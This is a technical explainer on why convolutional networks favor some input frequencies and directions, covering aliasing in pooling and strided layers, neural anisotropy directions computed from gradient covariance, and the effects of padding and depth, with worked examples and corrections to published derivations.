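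Misiakiewicz and Mei treat averaging and subsampling separately, and averaging alone produces these weights. Without subsampling there is no aliasing, and a moving average is invertible at every frequency where m̂ is not zero. So a frequency can need more data even when all its information is still present. Misiakiewicz and Mei conjecture, with numerical support, that subsampling leaves the low-frequency components roughly unchanged as long as the step is no longer than the averaging window.

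Their simulation resembles the pooling-removal experiment. They fitted two functions with d = 30, each a sum of products of three neighboring pixels. In the low-frequency function, all the products have a plus sign, and in the high-frequency one, the signs alternate along the row.

- The convolutional kernel without pooling had the same test error on both functions.
- With averaging over five positions, it did worse on the high-frequency function than on the low-frequency one. The formula gives the two functions weights of 0.2 and 5.
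- With averaging over the whole row, it could not learn the high-frequency function at all. Its error was no lower than that of always answering zero.

The bias is also useful for learning functions that don't change when the image shifts, because averaging over ω positions cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about ω. But it makes functions that depend on exact position harder to learn. D(v) with a high-frequency v is one such task, because moving a fine wave by half its period turns one class into the other.

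The NTK does not account for feature learning, the changes in a network's internal filters during training. Misiakiewicz and Mei also leave max pooling and networks with several layers to future work. Their result supports the idea that averaging makes some frequencies harder to learn, but it cannot predict the accuracy of VGG-11 or DenseNet-121.

### Max pooling

The aliasing equation is exact for linear average pooling, but many networks use max pooling, which is not linear. For a pair of values a and b,

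max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

Max pooling over pairs is therefore average pooling plus a term that depends on the size of the difference between the two values but not on its sign. The average has the frequency bias worked out above. The added term can carry information about fine detail, but it mixes frequencies in a way that no list of factors m̂ can describe.

For the fastest wave, both average pooling and max pooling make the two classes identical when there is no noise. Up to scale, the classes contain 1, −1, 1, −1 and −1, 1, −1, 1, so every pooling window has an average of 0 and a maximum of 1. A convolution before the pooling layer does not help. One class is the other shifted by one pixel, so the outputs of the convolution are also shifted copies of each other. These outputs repeat every two pixels, so each window contains the same two values for both classes. On an image with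 2×2 windows, this happens for every wave that alternates at each pixel along at least one axis.

This argument fails at the edges of the image if the network uses padding. LeNet usually has no padding, so the argument may explain some of its failures on noiseless data.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also analyze a version of their model with a ReLU. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the average statistics of this version's input gradient match those of the linear model. But they apply the ReLU to Fourier coefficients, one frequency at a time. A real network applies it to values at positions in the image, which can create new frequencies, so the calculation doesn't show how ReLU and pooling interact in practice.

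### Strided convolutions

Many networks reduce resolution with strided convolutions instead of pooling. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation*, a 2025 paper on labeling images pixel by pixel, notes that many current models use either method to shrink their feature maps by a factor of two at a time. Each such reduction makes any wave with more than a quarter of a cycle per pixel look like a slower one.

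Aliasing has milder consequences in a strided convolution because the layer has many filters and learns them. Suppose one filter computes the sum of each pair of pixels and another computes the difference. Each output alone is ambiguous, but together they determine both pixels, so even the fastest wave can be recovered. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025) give the general condition for aliasing to cancel in *Aliasing in Convnets*. For each pair of frequencies that merge, the products of each filter's responses at the two frequencies must sum to zero over all filters. This can happen even when every filter aliases. If the sums are not zero, the layer can still be invertible, as long as they are small enough compared with the filters' combined response at each frequency.

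Different channels can carry different frequencies, which avoids mixing them. But average pooling applies the same average to every channel, so if it blocks a frequency, it blocks it in all of them.

A strided convolution also lacks average pooling's built-in preference for low frequencies. Filters with independent random weights respond equally strongly to all frequencies on average, so a single strided layer with such filters starts training without favoring low ones. The information-loss argument for one pooling channel therefore does not automatically apply to networks that downsample mainly by striding.

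### Why the accuracy maps are not simply low-pass

A low-pass system passes slow waves and weakens fast ones. Measured accuracy does not fall steadily from the center of the frequency map to the edges, as it would if one two-pixel average were the only factor. The linear theory explains part of the difference.

Two average-pooling layers in a row, each with a window of two and S = 2, can remove a wave from the eight-sample signal while only weakening a faster one. The first layer keeps 71% of the height of a wave of frequency 2 but only 38% of one of frequency 3. After subsampling to four values, the wave of frequency 2 has become the fastest possible wave, and the second layer removes it. The wave of frequency 3 now looks like one of frequency 1, and the second layer keeps 71% of its remaining height.

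Two such layers are equivalent to one average over four pixels with S = 4. Wider averages generally block some intermediate frequencies but let part of the higher ones through. For example, a four-pixel average on 128 samples blocks frequency 32 completely but keeps 27% of the height of frequency 47. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues simulated the deep linear model with 128 samples and S = 4, and they note that training was not always slower at higher frequencies.

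Preventing aliasing would make the bias more regular without removing it. *Morphological Representation Theory in the Fourier Inf-Semilattice* (Angulo, 2026) distinguishes weakened frequencies from lost ones. Dividing by the window's response restores a weakened frequency to its original strength, but a frequency at which the response is zero cannot be recovered. Strided pooling avoids aliasing only if the window blocks every frequency too high for the coarser grid to represent, which a plain average does not do. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) describes a layer that meets this condition by computing the Fourier transform, keeping only the low frequencies and transforming back. In the eight-sample example, such a layer would raise the best accuracy for frequency 1 from 99.2% to 100% and lower it for frequency 3 from 66.1% to chance.

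In deep networks, learned filters and nonlinear functions sit between the pooling layers. Adding a constant, called a bias, to a wave and then applying a ReLU can turn it into a sum that also contains faster waves, so part of the difference between the classes reaches the next pooling layer at other frequencies. In the scattering networks that Häberle and Bölcskei study, if a filter passes R neighboring frequencies, squaring the magnitude of its output can produce up to 2R − 1 frequencies. Global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image, can add further patterns when combined with padding.

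There is no exact theory for the whole network. Häberle and Bölcskei obtain only an upper bound on the separation capacity of general multilayer networks, because the outputs of different layers and filters can depend on one another. Their filters are also fixed, so the bound does not account for training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated the preferred directions of complete networks numerically, and DenseNet-121's directions, ranked by preference, did not run in order from low to high frequency.

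## Computing the preferred directions of an untrained network

Every cell of an accuracy map takes a full training run, and the map covers only the directions that the researchers chose in advance, out of infinitely many in a 1,024-dimensional space. A network's accuracy along two waves doesn't determine its accuracy along a mixture of them, so a map of single waves can miss the patterns that the network learns best. Testing random directions doesn't help, because nearly all of them give the same accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reasoned that a bias built into an architecture should be visible before training, so they looked for it in networks with random weights.

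The neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of an architecture are an ordered set of orthonormal vectors u₁, ..., u_D, ranked by the network's preference for separating data along them. D is the number of input dimensions, and orthonormal vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The definition doesn't specify how to measure preference, so the method needs a proxy that can be computed without training.

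### Separating two points

The stand-in comes from the smallest possible classification task. It has two images, x with the label +1 and x + v with the label −1, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call a discriminative dipole. A network f separates them confidently if its outputs for the two are far apart:

q(v) = g(|f(x) − f(x + v)|)

The function g can be any increasing function, such as g(t) = t². Since moving along v changes the output by roughly v · ∇f(x), the confidence is approximately g(|v · ∇f(x)|).

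A network that starts with low confidence may still learn quickly, so the useful quantity is how fast training can raise q. Let ∇_θ q be the gradient of q with respect to the weights θ. A training step of size η in the direction that increases q changes the weights by η∇_θ q, which raises q by about η‖∇_θ q‖². The larger the gradient's norm, the faster the network learns to separate the two points.

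For g(t) = t², the chain rule gives

∇_θ q = 2 (v · ∇f) Bv

where B is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one row per weight and one column per pixel. Each entry measures how much the output's slope at one pixel changes when one weight changes. The speed is therefore a product of how strongly the network already responds to v and how easily a change in the weights can alter that response.

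Lemma 2 of the paper averages this over random starting weights. If the slope of g is at most α|t| + β, then

E‖∇_θ q‖ ≤ α √(E(v · ∇f)²) √(E‖Bv‖²) + β E‖Bv‖

where E stands for the average. The step from the chain rule to the lemma is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The paper prints α² in the first term, but its own proof gives α. For g(t) = t², with α = 2 and β = 0, the misprint makes the bound twice as large and doesn't affect the order of the directions.

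### The gradient covariance

Both averages in the lemma depend on v through a fixed matrix. The first is

E(v · ∇f)² = vᵀCv, with C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

The matrix C, the gradient covariance, has 1,024 rows and columns. The entry for two pixels is the average product of the slopes at those pixels. Movahedi and colleagues call this matrix the average geometry. They explain that averaging products is better than averaging the gradients themselves because slopes of opposite sign can cancel, so the average gradient may be zero even if every network responds strongly to the input.

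The eigenvectors of C, sorted by eigenvalue, rank the directions. C has 1,024 perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each unit eigenvector v is vᵀCv, the mean squared slope of random networks along v. The first eigenvector is therefore the direction with the largest mean squared slope, and each later one has the largest among directions perpendicular to all those before it. The eigenvectors of E[BᵀB] rank directions in the same way for the second average in the lemma, because E‖Bv‖² = vᵀE[BᵀB]v.

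Movahedi and colleagues give an example that is small enough to check by hand. The network has three input pixels, a convolution with two weights θ₁ and θ₂, and an average over the kernel's two positions. Its input gradient is ½(θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂). If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ_θ², the gradient covariance is σ_θ²/4 times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). (The paper has σ_θ²/2, a slip that changes only the scale.)

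| Eigenvector | Pattern | Eigenvalue, in units of σ_θ²/4 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | one brightness change, strongest in the middle | 3 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | dark on the left, light on the right | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | alternating | 0 |

The zero means that the gradient has no component along the alternating pattern for any values of the two weights, so training cannot make this network respond to that pattern.

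In this example the mixed derivative gives the same ranking. The rows of B are ½(1, 1, 0) and ½(0, 1, 1), so BᵀB is again the same matrix up to scale. This happens whenever the input gradient is a fixed linear function of the weights, because then ∇f = Bᵀθ and C = σ_θ²BᵀB. The rankings need not agree for a deep network, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the two sets of vectors "surprisingly aligned" for most of the networks they examined. They suspect that the alignment has a common origin in the architecture but do not identify it.

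### How many networks respond to a direction

The gradient covariance also has an interpretation that does not involve training speed. If a network is to separate data along v, its output must change along v. So one can ask what fraction of all random weight settings already produce a slope above some threshold. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average, gives

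P((v · ∇f)² ≥ η) ≤ vᵀCv / η

where η is now the threshold. If vᵀCv is small, few weight settings respond strongly to v, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network will have a harder time finding one of them.

In the three-pixel example with σ_θ = 1, the inequality implies that at most 75% of networks have a squared slope of 1 or more along the first eigenvector, at most 25% along the second and none along the third. If the weights are Gaussian, the true shares are about 25%, 5% and zero, so the bound is loose but ranks the three directions correctly. A small value of vᵀCv means that few networks respond strongly along v, but a large value can come from many networks with moderate slopes or from a few with very steep ones.

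### Algorithm 1

Nobody can calculate C exactly for real architectures, so Algorithm 1 of the paper estimates it by sampling. The settings below are the LeNet settings from the published script *lenet_nad.py*.

1. Choose an image x at which to measure the gradients. The script uses a single image of Gaussian noise.
2. Draw random weights from the distribution that the architecture normally starts with.
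3. Estimate the input gradient by finite differences, raising and lowering each pixel by a step h. With 1,024 pixels this takes 2,048 evaluations of the network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new weights. The script does this for 10,000 networks, which makes about 20 million evaluations.
5. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the 10,000 gradients. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, which are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and sorts them from largest to smallest eigenvalue.

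The algorithm uses no training images or labels. Training LeNet once for each of 1,024 directions, with 10,000 images and 20 epochs each time, would require a forward and a backward pass for each of about 205 million images. The algorithm needs less than a tenth of that computation, and it finds the directions instead of testing ones chosen in advance.

The method still takes a lot of computation for larger images. A NeurIPS reviewer of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' paper objected to this and doubted that the method could handle 255×255 images. For a grayscale image of that size, step 3 would take 130,050 evaluations per network, and the covariance matrix would have over four billion entries.

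The code uses PCA, which subtracts the average gradient before computing the covariance. This is harmless here because the random weights of the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average gradient is zero apart from sampling error. The algorithm's code, *nad_computation.py*, returns singular values, but the LeNet script saves them in a file labeled as eigenvalues. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so if two saved numbers differ by a factor of 10, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100.

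Sampling also makes the eigenvalues look more unequal than they are. If the true variance is the same in every direction and the gradients behave like Gaussian vectors, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory predicts that 10,000 samples in 1,024 dimensions will give estimated eigenvalues between about 0.46 and 1.74 times the true value. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw a mild decline in the eigenvalues for their fully connected network, which they attribute to the finite number of samples.

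### The step of 100

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that they needed a large finite-difference step, h = 100, to get meaningful results. The tiny step normally used to approximate a slope at one point did not give meaningful results, and neither did the exact slope computed by backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training. They believe that a large step captures the coarse shape of the function and hides small local fluctuations, but they leave the explanation to future research.

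The step is much larger than the images themselves. In the LeNet script, a typical pixel has a value of about 1, and the whole image, as a vector, has a length of about 32. If a single pixel is raised by 100, that pixel dominates the image.

A scaling argument shows what the algorithm then measures, at least for a ReLU network without bias terms. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If eᵢ is the image with a 1 at pixel i and zeros elsewhere, then

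[f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h = ½ [f(x/h + eᵢ) − f(x/h − eᵢ)]

With h = 100, the background x/h is nearly blank, so Algorithm 1 measures how the network responds to a single light or dark pixel. The choice of x therefore matters much less than it would for an exact gradient. This doesn't explain why exact gradients give poor results.

Movahedi and colleagues also stayed close to the blank image but used a different method. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, which gave much better estimates of the gradient covariance. They attribute ReLU's worse estimates to numerical problems. They also averaged over many random inputs instead of using one, and the estimates varied least when those inputs had standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.00001. The gradient at a blank image was also a fairly good approximation. Near zero, GELU is close to multiplication by one half,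 so most of the network's nonlinearity disappears on tiny inputs.

Neither group chose these settings on theoretical grounds. Movahedi and colleagues chose the input scale that gave the best correlation between the eigenvalues and the gap between training and test accuracy, which the eigenvalues are supposed to predict. This makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it is. But adjusting one number gives far too little freedom to rank a thousand directions correctly by chance.

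### Algorithm 2

The NADs can also be computed from the mixed derivative B. For a large network, B can have more than a trillion entries, too many to store, so Algorithm 2 finds its leading directions without constructing it. The algorithm uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose. It estimates the product of B and v from the difference between the weight gradients at x + hv and x − hv. To multiply the transpose by a vector of weights, it backpropagates to the input.

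Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran Algorithm 2 on LeNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and omitted DenseNet-121 because it required too much computation. The first few NADs resembled those from Algorithm 1, especially in their frequency content, but were much noisier. The researchers attribute the noise partly to the second derivatives of a randomly initialized network, which are orders of magnitude smaller than the first derivatives, so numerical errors have a larger effect. They also attribute it to power iteration, which is less exact than the full eigendecomposition used in Algorithm 1.

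The algorithm's averaging may add to the noise. As printed, it averages the product Bv over all the random networks before continuing, whereas Lemma 2 involves the average of the squared length ‖Bv‖². Contributions with opposite signs cancel when Bv is averaged, but not when ‖Bv‖² is. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used only the NADs from Algorithm 1 in their experiments.

### Checks against known answers

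The gradient covariance has an exact formula for a few simple models, so one can compare the method's results with what these models are known to learn.

Logistic regression has the score θ · x, so its input gradient is θ. If the weights are independent and random with variance σ_θ², the gradient covariance is σ_θ²I. Its eigenvalues are all equal, so the method finds no preferred direction. Consistent with this, logistic regression reaches perfect accuracy on every D(v).

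The result is the same for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no bias terms. A hidden unit with weight vector φ contributes φφᵀ to the covariance if φ · x is positive and nothing otherwise. Since φ and −φ are equally likely, have the same product φφᵀ and are never both active, the ReLU halves the average. With n hidden units, the covariance is (n/2)σ_θ²σ_φ²I. The paper gives two different constants, but it is correct that the covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix. Movahedi and colleagues extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth.

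Of these examples, only the linear model of pooling, f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x), has a bias to detect. Its gradient covariance is proportional to diag(m²), so the eigenvectors are single waves, ordered by how well the pooling filter passes them. The mixed derivative and the earlier curvature argument about training speed give the same order.

When average pooling uses a window as long as its step, ordering frequencies by their eigenvalues in the gradient covariance is the same as ordering them by the best possible accuracy, even though the covariance contains no term for the noise that aliasing mixes into the signal. The squared factors m̂² of all the frequencies that merge add up to one, so the signal-to-noise ratio after pooling is (ε/σ)√(m̂²/(1 − m̂²)), which rises with m̂². With overlapping windows, the two orders can differ.

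These examples also show that NADs are not always unique. In the pooling model, a cosine and a sine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues, so any two perpendicular combinations of them are equally valid NADs. For logistic regression, every orthonormal basis is a valid set of NADs. When eigenvalues are equal, or closer together than the sampling error, the order of the corresponding NADs has no meaning.

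### The NADs of real networks

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues published precomputed NADs for logistic regression, LeNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The NADs of the four convolutional networks differ so much that the researchers call them a signature of the architecture. The frequencies in each network's first few NADs lie inside the regions where that network had learned single waves well. Most of these networks favor low frequencies overall, but the NADs of DenseNet-121 in particular are not ordered by frequency.

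The NADs of ResNet-18 are far from single waves. On a frequency map, they look like combs, with many separate spikes. Patterns that repeat every few pixels have such spectra. For example, the row 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 consists of frequencies 0, 2 and 4 in equal measure. Subsampling is a plausible source of the combs, because it treats pixels on the coarser grid differently from those in between and merges frequencies at regular intervals. However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not investigate how each layer shapes the NADs. The combs show that the Fourier basis was only an approximation to ResNet-18's preferred directions, which mix waves from different parts of the map.

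### Accuracy by NAD index

To test the ranking, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the single-direction experiment with NADs in place of waves, again with ε = 1 and σ = 3. The test accuracy of LeNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 fell steadily from the first NADs to the last, and VGG-11 did much the same. With waves, accuracy had not fallen steadily as frequency increased. The result is strong evidence for the method because the ranking came entirely from random weights, before any training on the data.

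The size of the eigenvalues, as well as their order, helped predict accuracy. In networks whose eigenvalues fell off quickly, accuracy dropped at an earlier index and more sharply. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had the strongest bias by this measure, although they are also the best of these networks at classifying photographs. A strong bias evidently does not hurt accuracy when the useful features lie along the preferred directions.

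Training speed also followed the ranking, with networks taking longer to train on late NADs. The researchers chose the noise level in those runs to make the differences between directions clearer, so the curves show the order of the directions but not the typical size of the effect.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that NADs "completely characterize" performance on data with a single separating feature. Their results support this for the order of the directions. But the accuracy for any one direction also depends on the noise and the number of training images, and no formula converts an eigenvalue into an accuracy.

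Movahedi and colleagues included a fully connected network in their experiment on data with nearly equal variance in all directions. The network did about equally well for every eigenvector of its gradient covariance, as expected from the flat spectrum of eigenvalues.

### Limits of the method

Lemma 2 gives only an upper limit on the speed of learning, so a network may still learn a direction with a high limit slowly. The lemma also covers only the start of training on two noiseless points, whereas the failures on D(v) involve thousands of images and a network that memorizes their noise. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper did not explain how the speed of training identifies the bias. The lemma makes a connection between the two plausible, but the main evidence for it is the experiment with NAD indices.

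For g(t) = t², the bound is 2√(vᵀCv · vᵀE[BᵀB]v), which depends on both the gradient covariance C and E[BᵀB]. Ranking directions by the eigenvectors of C alone therefore assumes that the two matrices have similar eigenvectors. If they didn't, the ranking could be misleading.

Logistic regression shows how such a disagreement can arise. Suppose its starting weights are larger, on average, in the left half of the image than in the right. The gradient covariance then ranks directions in the left half first, although the architecture is unchanged and training can change every weight equally easily. Here B is the identity matrix, which correctly indicates no preference. If all the weights start at zero, the gradient covariance is zero and gives no ranking, yet logistic regression still learns well from that starting point. So NADs computed with Algorithm 1 describe an architecture together with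 its usual random initialization.

The computed directions can also depend on the image at which the gradients are evaluated. In the pooling model with a ReLU, the gradient covariance at a single input has entries that link the frequencies merged by aliasing. In the eight-sample example, these entries rotate the eigenvector for frequency 1 by about 9 degrees toward or away from frequency 3, depending on the signs of the input's Fourier coefficients. Averaging over symmetrically distributed inputs cancels these rotations, which is a reason to average over many inputs, as Movahedi and colleagues do.

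The method also assumes that the network outputs a single number, so it does not apply directly to networks that generate data. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* notes that there is still no unified theory of preferred directions for these networks. It studies the classifiers that a generative network implicitly defines.

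## Effects of padding, depth, skip connections and normalization

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues isolated the effect of pooling alone and left the other layers to future research. Their networks also differ in padding, depth, skip connections and normalization, and any of these could help explain why each architecture has its own NADs.

Movahedi and colleagues later derived the gradient covariance of some simple untrained networks:

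- Theorem A.2 covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections. Their gradient covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, so they have no preferred directions.
- Theorem A.3 covers a single convolutional filter followed by global average pooling. Its gradient covariance is not a multiple of the identity.
- Corollary A.4 adds batch normalization to that network.

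A five-pixel example is enough to check the two theorems, and both turn out to need a correction.

### Padding without pooling

In a simple example, a filter with three weights, a, b and c, moves along a row of five pixels one pixel at a time. The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. A final fully connected layer multiplies each result by a separate random weight, also with variance one, and adds the products.

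The slope of the output with respect to a pixel is a sum with one term for each filter position that covers the pixel. The average product of the slopes for two different pixels is zero, because no position applies the same filter weight to both. The average squared slope for a single pixel equals the number of positions that cover it.

| Padding | Filter positions | Average squared slope at each pixel |
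|---|---|---|
| Circular (the row wraps around) | 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Zeros | 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| None | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |

These numbers are the diagonal of the gradient covariance, and all its other entries are zero. With circular padding, the matrix is three times the identity, as in Theorem A.2. With zero padding or no padding, it isn't a multiple of the identity, so the theorem isn't exact for convolutional networks that use either. The proof starts from a fully connected hidden layer and doesn't account for image edges. Adding a ReLU after the filter halves every entry.

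Adding layers weakens the influence of edge pixels further. By the same argument, the average squared slope at a pixel in a deeper ReLU network without pooling is proportional to the number of paths from that pixel to the final layer. With two zero-padded layers, the path counts across a five-pixel row are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. With ten layers and a 32-pixel row, the value at an edge pixel is 29% of the value in the middle. For a 32×32 image with 3×3 kernels, the value at a corner pixel is 9% of the value in the middle.

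Zero padding makes the network favor some positions in the image over others, but it has little effect on which frequencies the network favors. A wave extends across the whole row, so weak edges reduce the response to every wave by about the same amount. With one zero-padded layer and 32 pixels, the average squared slope is between 2.87 and 3 for every wave in the Fourier basis. This fits the fairly even accuracy that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured after they removed pooling.

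### Padding with global average pooling

Now suppose the network averages the filter's outputs over all positions instead of giving each one its own weight. With circular padding, each pixel is multiplied once by each of the three filter weights, so the slope is (a + b + c)/5 for every pixel. The gradient covariance then has rank one, meaning only one of its eigenvalues is nonzero. The corresponding direction is average brightness, and the network can't respond to anything else, whatever its filter weights are.

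With zero padding, the slope is (a + b)/5 at the first pixel and (b + c)/5 at the last, and stays the same in between. The rank rises to three:

| Direction (not scaled to length one) | Pattern | Share of the total squared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69, 1, 1, 1, 0.69 | nearly uniform brightness | 90% |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 | left end against right end | 8% |
| 1, −0.46, −0.46, −0.46, 1 | both ends against the middle | 2% |

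Without padding, the rank is also three, and the share of the first direction falls to 71%. The edges of the image therefore slightly weaken the bias of global averaging, although in a network without pooling they create a much milder bias of their own. Real networks are less restricted than this one because a ReLU between the filter and the average lets other patterns affect the output.

These matrices have large off-diagonal entries, which conflicts with how Movahedi and colleagues describe Theorem A.3. Their formula, which is correct, sums one matrix for every pair of filter positions. They describe each matrix as diagonal, with ones at the pixels that both positions cover, and conclude that the gradient covariance is diagonal too. But when the two positions differ, each filter weight meets a different pixel at each position. The matrix links those two pixels, so its ones lie off the diagonal.

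The mistake matters most for circular padding. A diagonal matrix would have equal entries there and imply no preferred direction, when in fact the network responds only to average brightness. Movahedi and colleagues' own three-pixel example has off-diagonal entries as well. (The printed theorem also includes a batch normalization layer, which the proof leaves out.)

The gradient covariance matrices of larger networks also have off-diagonal structure. LeNet's has non-zero entries in a band around the diagonal, and those of ResNet-18 and the vision transformer have a repeating pattern. The fully connected network's matrix looks like the identity, and its eigenvalues cover a much narrower range than those of the other three. In the experiment on data with nearly equal variance in all directions, the three networks' test accuracy rose with the eigenvalues for linear, quadratic and sinusoidal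 labels. This links the matrix's structure to what a network learns, but the three architectures differ in too many ways to show which layer is responsible.

### Experiments on padding

*Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) studies padding in decoders, networks whose layers never shrink the image. It proves that zero padding adds low-frequency content to a layer's values if their average isn't zero. For example, a row of five ones contains only frequency 0. Adding two zeros at the end creates a step, and the squared magnitudes of frequencies 1, 2 and 3 rise from 0 to 3.2, 1.6 and 0.2.

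In a five-layer network with 7×7 kernels, tested on a collection of photographs, zero padding produced stronger low frequencies than circular padding. Mirror padding, which reflects the image at its border, also strengthened low frequencies to some extent.

This is reasonable evidence that zero padding changes the frequencies inside a network. It's much weaker evidence about what a classifier can learn, because Tang and colleagues measured the strength of internal signals and did not train classifiers on features of different frequencies. They also caution that their results are hard to extend to image classification because they did not analyze max pooling.

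The effect of padding on position has better support. A layer with a 3×3 kernel, a stride of two and one pixel of padding on each side uses the padding unevenly on a 32-pixel row. The first window includes the zero on the left, but the last window ends at the final pixel, so the zero on the right is never used. *Mind the Pad* (Reblitz-Richardson and colleagues, 2020) found that such uneven padding leads to asymmetric learned weights. It can also create blind spots, image areas where an object detector misses small objects.

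*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that trained networks use between 1% and 3% of their complexity to detect the edge of the image. Networks with fixed padding still score better when the training and test images come from the same source, which is why the practice continues.

Both the calculation and the experiments therefore show that padding makes a network treat positions differently. None of these studies trained networks on D(v) with different types of padding, so padding's contribution to the accuracy maps is unknown.

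### Depth and random filters

DenseNet-121 was the deepest network in the single-direction experiment and generalized for the fewest directions. If the filters are random with mean zero, the layers have no average preference for particular directions, so depth can't explain this result by multiplying a small preference over 121 layers.

With circular padding and no nonlinear functions, a stack of filters multiplies each wave by one factor per layer. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove this in Lemma 3 of *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. A filter with K independent weights of mean zero and variance σ² has an average squared response of Kσ² at every frequency. The layers are independent, so the average for L layers is (Kσ²)^L, which is also the same at every frequency.

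A single network can still be very uneven. Suppose every filter has two weights, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the signs match, the filter passes slow waves and blocks the fastest one. If they differ, it passes fast waves and blocks average brightness. With four such layers on a row of eight pixels, the squared responses are:

| Filters with matching signs | Share of networks | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
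|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 256 | 136 | 16 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0 | 23 | 16 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0 | 0.7 | 16 | 23 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.1 | 16 | 136 | 256 |
| Average | | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Every column averages 16, yet seven out of eight networks don't respond at all to k = 0 or k = 4. The gradient covariance contains only the averages, so it shows no preference here.

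Gaussian filters behave similarly. The logarithm of the total response is a sum of one random term per layer, so its variance grows in proportion to depth. In a ten-layer network with wide filters and one channel per layer, the squared response at a typical frequency has a spread of about a factor of 58 in either direction. But real networks have many channels, whose fluctuations largely cancel, and with 64 channels per layer the factor is only about 1.5. The favored frequencies also change with every new set of random weights. Depth alone is therefore a poor explanation for regions of high and low accuracy that are specific to an architecture.

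A preference for low frequencies does appear if the filter weights have a non-zero mean. For L layers with one channel and a K×K kernel, Tang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 gives an average squared response of

(μ²|R|² + K²σ²)^L

Here μ is the mean of the weights, σ is their standard deviation, and |R| is the response of a kernel filled with ones. |R| is K² at frequency zero and generally smaller at high frequencies. If μ is zero, the formula gives the same flat average as before.

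Tang and colleagues argue that training usually moves the mean weight slightly away from zero, and that depth multiplies the effect. They tested this with five layers of 9×9 kernels, using a standard deviation of 0.01 and means of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Low frequencies became stronger as the mean increased. According to the single-channel formula, with a mean of 0.001, the average squared response to uniform brightness is about 19 times the response to a wave that a uniform kernel blocks. With a mean of 0.01, it is nearly four billion times as large. Their networks had 16 channels in most layers, so these ratios only indicate how fast the effect can grow.

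In another test, photographs passed through 50 convolutional layers, and their low frequencies became stronger with each layer. The network also had zero padding and ReLUs, which make all values non-negative and so push their average above zero. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of padding and ReLUs.

They also compared kernel widths of 1, 3 and 5, and found a larger share of low frequencies with smaller kernels. This is hard to interpret, because a 1×1 kernel multiplies every frequency by the same number and so cannot itself increase the share of low ones. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so a network with 1×1 kernels may only be preserving the low frequencies already in its input.

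### Depth and training in linear networks

Depth has a clearer effect on the solution that training reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues studied L-layer linear networks in which the last layer is fully connected and the others are circular convolutions with filters as wide as the input. Like logistic regression, such a network computes β · x for some vector β. It can represent every β, so any bias must come from training.

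They proved the following for gradient descent on linearly separable data, assuming that training drives the loss to zero and settles on a direction:

- A fully connected linear network of any depth converges to the boundary with the largest margin, the same one that logistic regression finds.
- A convolutional network with two layers converges to the β that separates the training data with the smallest sum of |β̂[k]|, where β̂[k] are the Fourier coefficients of β.
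- With L layers, the sum is of |β̂[k]|^(2/L), and training reaches a stationary point of this problem, which need not be the best solution.

This happens because gradient descent favors small weights. By Lemma 3, each coefficient β̂[k] is a product of L weights, one from each layer. The sum of the squares of these weights is smallest when all L have equal size. Each then has size |β̂[k]|^(1/L), and the sum is L|β̂[k]|^(2/L).

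This penalty favors solutions that use few frequencies. Spreading a β of fixed length evenly over four waves instead of one multiplies the penalty by 2 in a two-layer network, by 2.8 with four layers and by 3.5 with ten. In a fully connected network, the penalty does not change.

The formula depends only on the sizes of the coefficients, not on which waves they belong to. If v in D(v) is a single wave, the correct boundary uses one frequency, so this bias should help equally for every such v. That is compatible with the results without pooling, but it can't explain why a network with pooling learns one wave and fails on another.

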